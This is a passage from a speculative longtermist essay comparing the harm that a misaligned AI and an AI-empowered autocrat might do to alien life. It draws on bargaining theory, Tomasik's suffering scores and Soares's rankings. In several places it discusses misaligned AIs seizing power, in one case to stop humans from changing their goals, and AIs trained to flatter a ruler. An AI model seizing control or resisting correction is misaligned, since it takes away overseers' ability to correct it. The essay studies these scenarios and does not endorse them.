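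Millidge thinks attack and defense would be much more evenly matched between neighboring stars. The two powers might fight at this range if they first met in galaxies that both had only just reached. Millidge expects any wars there to be short and the winner to keep the galaxy from then on. *The Offense Defense Balance and The Costs of Anarchy* (Bressler, Trager and Dafoe, 2024) models two states that choose how heavily to arm and whether to attack. The states do best when defense is strong and worst when neither attack nor defense has much of an advantage, because they then have to spend heavily on weapons to deter each other. Powell adds that a state may rationally choose war if deterring its rival forever would cost more than trying to remove the threat.

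A surprise attack to end that expense would risk retaliation. *MAD with aliens?* (Korhonen 2013) calculates this risk for an attacker who wants to destroy another civilization before it becomes dangerous. To escape punishment, the attacker must identify the right targets, hit them hard enough, and permanently destroy the victim's ability to strike back, and no third civilization can step in. If the attacker is 95 percent sure of each of these four conditions, the chance of a counterattack is 1 − 0.95⁴, or about 18.5 percent. At 90 percent, it is about 34 percent. The calculation treats the conditions as independent, and Korhonen leaves out attacks motivated by ideology.

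Third parties might also start a war that neither ruler wanted. Borisenko thinks cooperating civilizations would class self-replicating probes as hostile and destroy them. If so, either ruler could end up at war simply by expanding. He relies on Korhonen, who argues only that peaceful civilizations would have good reason to unite against an attacker.

### Dictators who answer to nobody

Fearon's main argument treats each state as a single rational actor. It sets aside leaders who enjoy the benefits of a war while other people suffer the harm, though Fearon considers them very important in practice. An autocrat is the clearest example. His machines would do the fighting, and if he attacked Andromeda, no retaliation could arrive for five million years. If he expected to die of old age, he would have little to fear from it, but he would not live to see a victory either.

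In *Strongmen and Straw Men* (2012), the political scientist Jessica Weeks compared how often different kinds of government started military disputes, from threats of force to full wars, between 1946 and 1999. She separated dictators who ruled alone from those whom other officials could hold to account, using experts' answers to questions such as whether the leader personally controlled the security forces. Dictators who ruled alone and military juntas both started more disputes than democracies did. Civilian dictatorships whose officials could hold the leader to account started disputes no more often than democracies.

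Weeks argues that when a dictator rules alone, nobody can reliably remove him for starting a foolish war, and that people who win such power tend to be unusually willing to use force. Saddam Hussein invaded Iran in 1980 and Kuwait in 1990, gained nothing lasting from either war, and still held power until the United States invaded Iraq in 2003. An AI-empowered autocrat would be even harder to remove. His AI advisers could estimate his chances of winning far better than Saddam's frightened generals could, unless he had trained the AIs to tell him what he wanted to hear.

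Weeks's results are some evidence that rule by one person makes war more likely, though many of the disputes she counted fell far short of war. She also compared only human governments, so her results can't show whether an autocrat would be more warlike than an AI.

An autocrat could also have demands that no peer would accept. Powell points out that Britain went to war in 1939 because the more its government learned about Hitler's aims, the less willing it was to satisfy them, and not because it was unsure what he wanted. A ruler who believed that his species or his creed must rule everywhere would put aliens in a similar position. They would also have little reason to trust him if they knew any human history, since Hitler invaded the Soviet Union less than two years after signing a non-aggression pact with it.

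Even a zealot might prefer to negotiate. Wiblin notes that an ideological attacker who wants the other side to stop doing something could probably trade for that change and give up much less than it would lose in a war. A deal would not satisfy an autocrat who wanted the glory of winning or the pleasure of destroying an enemy. Fearon's puzzle about why anyone accepts the losses of war assumes that nobody enjoys fighting for its own sake.

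An autocrat who had banned colonies for fear of losing control would have a different reason to attack. Korhonen suspects that the most dangerous civilization may be one that can build in space but stays in a single star system. One strike could destroy everything it has, so it might decide to strike first. But if the nearest peers are hundreds of millions of light-years away, the autocrat would have none within easy reach.

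### Spite and easily satisfied goals

A misaligned AI could want every galaxy and still live fairly peacefully alongside its neighbors. Millidge argues that a paperclip maximizer would not invade a well-defended galaxy, because the war would use up more matter and energy than it gained and leave the AI with fewer paperclips. The same AI would readily attack a neighbor if it stood to gain more than the war would use up.

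In Forethought's *Project Ideas* (2024), Lukas Finnveden lists traits that would make a misaligned AI better for other powers to deal with. He would want it to have no spite and to gain less and less from additional resources. The table applies both ideas to the 1,000 galaxies. In the table, a spiteful ruler dislikes each galaxy the aliens hold twice as much as it values one of its own.

| What the two sides want | Fewest galaxies the ruler would accept | Fewest the aliens would accept | Can they avoid war? |
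|---|---|---|---|
| Both want as many galaxies as possible | 400 | 400 | Yes |
| The ruler's goal has logarithmic value | 27 | 400 | Yes, easily |
| The ruler is spiteful | 533 | 400 | Yes, with less room to bargain |
| Both are spiteful | 533 | 533 | No |
| The ruler needs 700 galaxies and has no use for fewer | 700 | 400 | Only by drawing lots |

The AI with logarithmic utility would take a guaranteed 27 galaxies over a 50% chance of 800, because losing everything would be so bad for it. An AI with a satiable goal would settle for less than one galaxy. Aliens could exploit such an AI by demanding nearly everything, and it might arm itself heavily to stop them.

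If only the ruler were spiteful, the aliens could still avoid war by offering a larger share. But a smaller mistake about who was stronger could then start a war, and if both sides were spiteful, there might be no deal that both preferred to fighting. Spite is a greater worry with the autocrat, since Finnveden's example of how it can arise naturally is human sadism. He also thinks an AI might become spiteful if developers trained it only on zero-sum games, in which one player can gain only when another loses. He suggests testing this by comparing such models with others that had also played cooperative games.

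Finnveden's list also includes how an AI makes decisions. An AI that treats its own choice as evidence of what similar minds will choose may be more willing to cooperate. This could also affect how it deals with civilizations it can never contact, but that is a separate question.

The autocrat seems more likely than the AI to start a war against a well-defended peer. Once a ruler had weighed the likely losses, only doctrine, hatred or a desire for glory would still motivate an attack. Humans are known to have all three motives, while an AI would have them only if its training happened to produce them. In newly reached galaxies, where an attack might be worthwhile, an AI with an open-ended goal could be just as dangerous as the autocrat. It could also have more of those galaxies to fight over if it expanded faster.

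### Giving an AI something harmless to fear

In 2023 Jim Buhler proposed that developers who expect their AI to be misaligned should make it dislike something nobody else minds, such as blue cubes. Aliens could then threaten to make billions of blue cubes if the AI attacked them, and carrying out the threat would leave only the AI worse off. This could be especially useful when defense is strong, because aliens who could not take a galaxy from the AI could still make cubes at home.

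Buhler thinks a simple dislike may be easier to instill than human values, partly because it would not have to be exactly the one the developers intended. He admits that the plan would fail if developers could not control an AI's goals at all. Even if they did instill the dislike, the aliens would have to find out that the AI dislikes cubes, and the AI would have a strong reason to keep this secret. Greedy aliens who did find out could extort the AI by threatening to make cubes. The dislike could also cause the war it was meant to prevent, because the AI might decide to attack anyone capable of making cubes.

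Forethought describes a related idea, a surrogate goal, which protects the one being threatened. A ruler who cared about his subjects might sincerely come to hate blue cubes as well, so that a blackmailer would threaten him with cubes instead of threatening his subjects. This would work only if the blackmailer believed the new hatred was real and would last.

### Weaker species between two powers

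An autocrat might bargain with the aliens to save a weak species they were about to destroy, as Soares hopes humans would. He might do this out of sympathy or to look generous. He might also use the species as an excuse for a war he already wanted. An AI that cared slightly about living things could make the same bargain if it had to give up little enough, but a fully indifferent AI would offer nothing.

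The peer civilization might care about living worlds even if the ruler did not. It could then offer even an indifferent AI something in exchange for leaving those worlds alone, and the AI would agree if the offer was worth more to it than the stars it gave up. But a ruler who knew that the aliens cared could also threaten to destroy those worlds unless the aliens gave up territory. An indifferent AI and a callous autocrat would both have reason to try this if they thought it would work.

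In a war, life on planets would be in far more danger than either army, because planets follow predictable orbits and their inhabitants could not scatter. Even preparing for war could kill them. Millidge's careful defender removes the hydrogen from its stars and spreads it among moving habitats, so a planet that depended on one of those stars would lose its light.

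## Which would do more harm in total, and what does the answer depend on?

Either ruler might go hundreds of millions of years without meeting a peer, so most of the harm it did to aliens would probably fall on weaker life. The total depends on how many living worlds the ruler reached, how likely it was to harm each one, and how bad that harm was. Nobody knows these numbers, but a hypothetical example shows which matter most.

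### An example with invented numbers

Suppose there are 100 living worlds within reach of Earth. The AI always expands, and it destroys 90 of them. The autocrat has a 50 percent chance of expanding. If he does, he destroys 30 worlds, enslaves 10 and leaves the other 60 alone. These numbers are invented, but there are reasons to expect differences in these directions. An AI with an open-ended goal would have reason to take almost every star, while an autocrat might stay home for fear of losing control of his colonies, or might want something from living aliens.

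| | Worlds reached, on average | Worlds destroyed | Worlds enslaved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misaligned AI | 100 | 90 | 0 |
| Autocrat | 50 | 15 | 5 |

Suppose enslaving a world is k times as bad as destroying it. If destroying a world counts as one unit of harm, the AI does 90 units and the autocrat does 15 + 5k. The autocrat does more harm only if k is greater than 15.

That threshold changes a lot depending on the inputs. Each row of the next table changes one input and keeps the rest of the example the same.

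| Change to the example | The autocrat does more harm if k is above |
|---|---|
| None | 15 |
| The autocrat always expands | 6 |
| The AI travels at 0.9 of light speed and the autocrat at 0.5 | 102 |
| The autocrat enslaves 1 percent of the worlds he reaches | 150 |
| The AI expands only one time in five | 0.6 |
| The AI destroys only 10 percent of the worlds it reaches | 0 (he does more harm whatever k is) |
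| The AI also keeps 1 percent of worlds captive for experiments | 19 |
| The AI also keeps 5 percent of worlds captive for experiments | No value is high enough |

The ranking reverses most easily if the AI has a goal that can be satisfied or a little kindness. An AI that rarely expanded, or that spared nine worlds out of ten, could do less harm than the autocrat even if slavery were no worse than destruction. The last row reverses the ranking in the other direction, because enslavement is the only thing that makes the autocrat worse in the original example. An AI that kept as many aliens captive in equally bad conditions would remove that difference.

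Averages also hide how much autocrats differ. An average of five enslaved worlds per autocrat could mean that one autocrat in ten enslaves 50 and the other nine enslave none. Suppose that enslaving a world is 20 times as bad as destroying it. Each of the nine would then do 15 units of harm, far less than the AI's 90, but the tenth would do 1,015, raising the average to 115. Someone choosing between the two rulers could therefore believe that the autocrat would probably do less harm and still prefer the AI.

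### Do microbes count?

The example treats all living worlds alike, but most of them probably have only microbes, which can't be enslaved. Suppose 99 of the 100 worlds are microbial and one has animals or a civilization. If destroying a microbial world is as bad as destroying the inhabited one, the AI's extra destruction outweighs the autocrat's treatment of his few captives unless k is above 1,500. If microbes don't matter, the threshold goes back to 15. If a microbial world matters a hundredth as much as an inhabited one, the threshold is about 30.

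Someone who thinks every separate origin of life is precious should therefore worry mostly about the AI, unless it would spare microbes, perhaps out of curiosity. Someone who cares only about creatures with feelings can ignore nearly all the worlds either ruler would reach, and should worry much more about how the ruler would treat the few that have such creatures.

### How much worse is slavery than death?

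Whether 15 is an extreme value for k depends on what makes destruction bad. One answer is that it prevents good lives. Suppose each free alien life has a value of 1 and each enslaved life a value of −m. Destroying a civilization loses 1 for every alien who would have lived. Enslaving it loses that 1 and adds m units of misery, so k = 1 + m. For k to be above 15, a life of slavery would have to be more than 14 times as bad as a free life is good.

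The autocrat could also breed his captives. If he created B slaves for every alien who would otherwise have lived free, then k = 1 + Bm. If B were 20, k would be 21 even if a slave's life were only as bad as a free life is good (m = 1).

Some people think that preventing suffering matters much more than creating good lives. If only suffering counts, then destroying a civilization is bad only because of the fear and pain its members feel as they die, and the AI might kill them before they noticed anything. Slavery would continue for generations, and an AI-empowered autocracy could last millions of years. If each enslaved generation suffered as much as a dying one, the autocrat in the original example would overtake the AI in total suffering after 15 generations, or about 1,500 years if each generation lasted a century.

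On the same view, destroying alien animals can be a benefit. Tomasik, who cares most about reducing suffering, thinks that crushing the ants on a building site benefits them on the whole, because an ant's life contains so much suffering. Most wild animals on Earth die soon after birth. If alien animals live like that, a ruler who wiped them out quickly would prevent more suffering than one who protected their planet. Most people would find this conclusion hard to accept, but to reject it they would need a reason to think that the animals' lives are worth living or that something besides suffering matters.

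### Tomasik's scores for suffering

Tomasik comes closest to an overall estimate. He compares a misaligned AI, which he calls a "rogue AI", with an AI that carries out human values, and scores the suffering that each might cause across the universe. Negative scores mean more suffering. He made up the numbers and says they have huge error bars.

| Source of suffering | Misaligned AI | Human-inspired AI |
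|---|---|---|
| Robot workers and computer processes that can suffer | −20 | −30 |
| Painful experiments and scientific simulations | −80 | −60 |
| Extreme projects that humans would think crazy | −10 | |
| Simulations that people value for their own sake | | −100 |
| Sadists with access to computing power | | −15 |
| Simulations of nature for environmentalists | | −3 |
| Preserving wild animals on Earth and other planets | | −0.2 |
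| Finding ways to make the universe bigger or last longer | −100 | −70 |
| Undiscovered ways to reduce suffering | | +50 |
| Total | −210 | −228.2 |

Human empathy makes the experiments in the second column less painful, but humans want many more minds to exist. Paperclips need no computation once a factory has made them, while a simulated world full of happy people needs it constantly, and some of that computation might suffer. People might also run violent games whose monsters can feel pain, or simulate a party without caring about the insects a spider is eating on the ceiling.

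The totals are too close to support a firm conclusion about which AI would be worse. Later in the same essay, Tomasik says that a first guess might favor the human-inspired AI, although his own scores slightly favor the misaligned one. The largest uncertainties are about undiscovered physics. An AI that wanted to minimize something, such as the amount of cancer, might prefer a smaller universe, and Tomasik suggests that its score for undiscovered physics could then be +50 instead of −100, which alone would bring its total to −60. Without undiscovered physics and undiscovered ways to reduce suffering, the misaligned AI scores −110 and the human-inspired AI −208.2, mostly because of the simulations that people would want.

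Almost none of this concerns aliens. The only item that mentions them is the −0.2 for preserving wild animals, which is less than a thousandth of the human-inspired total. In that item, Tomasik counts leaving alien animals alone as the harm. Captured or simulated aliens might experience some of the suffering in experiments, but he doesn't say how much. He gives no score for killing aliens because he counts suffering, not deaths.

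Harm to aliens might be a small part of the total. A ruler who used whole stars to run minds could have vastly more minds than any planet ever held, so minds the ruler had made would probably experience most of the suffering in either future.

Tomasik has also written a story in which conquest plays a larger part. China wins a war in 2085 fought mostly by robots, and the AIs that run its military gradually take over all decisions. They keep humans around out of filial piety, extend the empire across the galaxy and plan to quash or absorb any aliens they meet. Tomasik expects most of the story to be wrong, but it shows how a misaligned AI could inherit an empire's ambitions. If that happened, the AI and a human autocracy might treat aliens in much the same way.

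### What would change for an autocrat?

Tomasik's scores for a human-inspired AI assume that it follows the values of humanity in general, so they have to change for a single ruler. A callous autocrat who is not a sadist wouldn't care whether experiments hurt, so they would score −80, as they do for the misaligned AI. He wouldn't look for new ways to reduce suffering, so the +50 would disappear. He would also ignore environmentalists and let nobody else torture simulated minds. If everything else stayed the same, his total would be −280.

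The largest remaining item is the −100 for simulations that people value for their own sake. A single autocrat might want far fewer of these than billions of people with different tastes would. If his score for them were only −10, his total would be −190, slightly better than the misaligned AI's. A sadistic autocrat would be much worse, at −430, if we multiply Tomasik's score for sadism by ten and add the result to the first autocrat's total.

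These revised scores are as invented as the originals, but they show that we can't use Tomasik's total for human values as the total for an autocrat. The outcome depends heavily on how cruel he is and how many minds he wants to create.

### Soares's ranking

Nate Soares, in *Superintelligent AI is necessary for an amazing future, but far from sufficient* (2022), ranks futures by how much they would contain of what humans would value after long reflection. He interprets those values generously, so they include caring about aliens for their own sake. Humans with well-aligned superintelligence come first, followed by humans who never build superintelligence, then a random alien species acting on what it would value after long reflection, and finally a misaligned AI. He thinks the value drops by a large factor at each step.

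Soares also gives rough odds for how well each future would go, converted to percentages in the table. A "good" future is at least as good as one full of lives like that of a fairly happy person in 2022.

| Who controls the space that Earth could reach | Good | Worse than good, but no worse than empty space | Worse than empty space |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humans with well-aligned superintelligence | About 100% | About 0% | About 0% |
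| Humans without superintelligence, if no aliens overrun them | 85% | 14% | 1% |
| Aliens with AI that serves their values | 46% | 49% | 5% |
| Misaligned AI | About 0% | About 100% | About 0% |

Soares calls these numbers off-the-cuff. He expects aliens to do better than a misaligned AI because evolution shaped them, as it shaped us, so they are more likely to care about some of the same things. But this similarity could also make them worse, because a creature that shares some of our values is more likely to care whether others suffer, and it might want them to suffer. He gives aliens a 5 percent chance of producing something worse than empty space, and the misaligned AI almost none. Someone who cared only about avoiding terrible futures could therefore use his numbers to rank the misaligned AI above the aliens.

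This ranking leaves out the autocrat. In the row for humans with well-aligned superintelligence, the AI aims at what humanity would ideally want, while the autocrat's AI aims at what he wants. He doesn't fit the row for humans without superintelligence either. Soares is optimistic about those humans largely because groups of pilgrims could always leave a failing society and try something new. Without that freedom, Soares sees a big chance that they would fall into a bad state and stay there. An autocrat who controlled every colony, or banned them all, would take that freedom away.

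Soares also compares each future with empty space, not with what was there before. If a misaligned AI destroyed a thousand alien civilizations and filled their galaxies with paperclips, that future would still rank roughly level with empty space. To estimate harm to aliens from his ranking, we would have to subtract the value of whatever those civilizations would have become.

Their loss might matter less if they had no feelings. Soares thinks it is two or three times as likely that few advanced alien species are sentient as that many are, although he sees about a one-in-four chance that he has made a huge mistake in his reasoning. Suppose only one enslaved world in four had anyone who could suffer, and enslaving the other three was no worse than destroying them. Enslaving the sentient world would then have to be more than 57 times as bad as destroying it for the average k to be above 15.

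### Are AIs more alien than aliens?

People disagree widely about how much value aliens or AIs would create. Some expect aliens to achieve 50 to 90 percent of the value humans could, and AIs that seize power only 10 to 30 percent. Others find it strange to trust aliens more than AIs, since AIs learn from human writing and aliens have had no contact with humans. *The expected value of extinction risk reduction is positive* is closer to Soares's view. It suggests that colonization by aliens or an uncontrolled AI may be worse on average than colonization by humanity's descendants, though those descendants might not live under an autocrat.

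Davidson's article for Forethought compares an AI with a human who seizes power. He argues that people fall far short of their own moral standards, while current AI models are kinder, more patient, more honest and less selfish than people. He also warns that future models may be less nice, because developers will devote more of the training to economically useful work.

One commenter on the Forethought article points out that the values of future AIs are much more uncertain than those of humans. Learning that an AI has seized power might therefore be much worse news about its values than learning the same about a human. Suppose humans' scores for niceness follow a bell curve with an average of 0 and a standard deviation (a measure of how widely they vary) of 1, while AIs' scores follow one with a better average of 1 but a standard deviation of 3. If only the worst 5 percent of each group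 would seize power, the humans who did so would average about −2.1 and the AIs about −5.2.

But seizing power may be weaker evidence of bad values in an AI than in a human. If only the worse half of AIs would seize power, they would average about −1.4, which is better than the worst 5 percent of humans. An AI might seize power only to stop humans from changing its goal, while a human who seized power would more likely want to dominate people.

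Another commenter on the Forethought article recalls that this was a common topic at the Center on Long-Term Risk, and that several people who had considered it concluded that a human takeover would probably be better on average. Like Davidson's conclusion, theirs is about which ruler would be better overall, not about aliens in particular.

### When would aliens do less harm?

A ruler who didn't colonize space would not necessarily save anyone, because aliens might eventually colonize it instead. In a separate essay, Tomasik calculates when colonization from Earth would cause less suffering than leaving the space to aliens. He first supposes that colonization guided by human values would score −0.5, and colonization by a random alien species −1. If the chance that aliens would come is P, leaving the space to them has an expected score of −P. Humans should then colonize only if P is above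 0.5.

But Tomasik gives a 50 percent chance that a misaligned AI or ruthless competition, rather than human values, would shape the colonization. He scores that outcome −1, which lowers the average for colonization from Earth to −0.75, so P must be above 0.75. He thinks it would be hard to be that confident that aliens would come.

Tomasik then lets the misaligned AI's score be any number H, and assumes that aliens are as likely as humans to lose control to one. With a 50 percent chance of that happening to either, colonization from Earth causes less suffering if

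P > (H − 0.5)/(H − 1)

| Score for colonization by a misaligned AI (H) | How likely aliens must be to come |
|---|---|
| 0 (it causes no suffering) | More than 50% |
| −1 | More than 75% |
| −2 | More than 83% |
| −10 | More than 95% |

Even if misaligned AIs caused no suffering, it would be better for Earth to colonize space than to stay out only if aliens were more likely than not to come. If misaligned AIs are terrible, colonization can be expected to do more harm than good whoever attempts it, and it is better for Earth to stay out unless another civilization is almost certain to colonize.

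This calculation matters to the comparison between the autocrat and the AI when one of them stays home. If both expanded equally, they would keep aliens out equally, and only their own conduct would matter. With an average alien score of −1, a mild autocrat who scored −0.4 would do less harm by expanding if P were above 0.4. A sadist who scored −3 would do less harm by staying home, however likely aliens were to come.

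### If others would have taken the space anyway

In *Other Civilizations Would Recover 84+% of Our Cosmic Resources*, Maxime Riché's best guess is that if humanity never spread through space, other civilizations would eventually take 84 percent of the resources it would have had. A more conservative estimate of 64 percent comes from earlier work, which estimated that humanity could expect to get about 5 percent of the reachable universe and that 36 percent of that share would go unused if humanity did not exist.

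Both figures depend on a disputed question about how to make decisions. Causal decision theory counts only what a choice causes, while evidential decision theory also counts what the choice is evidence for. If the universe is big enough to contain exact copies of you on identical planets, your choice is evidence that they are making the same one. A universe with many civilizations would probably contain more of those copies, so evidential decision theory gives crowded universes more weight. Causal decision theory gives most weight to universes where humanity's descendants could take the most space because no other civilizations are around. Riché finds that under causal decision theory, the claim that others would take most of the space is mostly wrong.

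The 84 percent is therefore a guide for people who accept a particular way of making decisions, not a forecast of how much space aliens will take. Riché mentions another reason it might be too low. If humans died out, another intelligent species could evolve on Earth, which may stay habitable for one or two billion years. But that would not happen under an autocrat who stayed on Earth and kept control of it. Late arrivals might also find less to take, because stars would have burned some of their fuel by then.

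If we use 84 percent anyway, the original example becomes less favorable to the autocrat. In the half of cases where he stays home, other civilizations reach 84 of the 100 living worlds. If they destroy 40 percent of those, the autocrat's future loses about 17 more worlds on average across all cases. More harm then happens under him than under the AI if enslavement is more than about 12 times as bad as destruction, down from 15. If the other civilizations are as destructive as the AI, the threshold falls to about 7. Whether to blame the autocrat for what aliens did because he stayed home is a separate question.

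Expansion would also harm the aliens who would otherwise have had the space. Of every 100 galaxies that a ruler took, 84 would have gone to someone else. If the chances of expanding were the same as in the example, the AI would deprive others of 84 galaxies on average and the autocrat 42. *Longtermist implications of aliens Space-Faring Civilizations* pairs Riché's claim with the hypothesis that other civilizations would create about as much value as humanity's would. If that value were large, losing those galaxies could be much worse than the destruction of a few planet-bound civilizations, and whichever ruler expanded more would cause more of that loss. But if the other civilizations would have filled the galaxies with slaves, a ruler who filled them with paperclips first might have prevented more harm than it caused.
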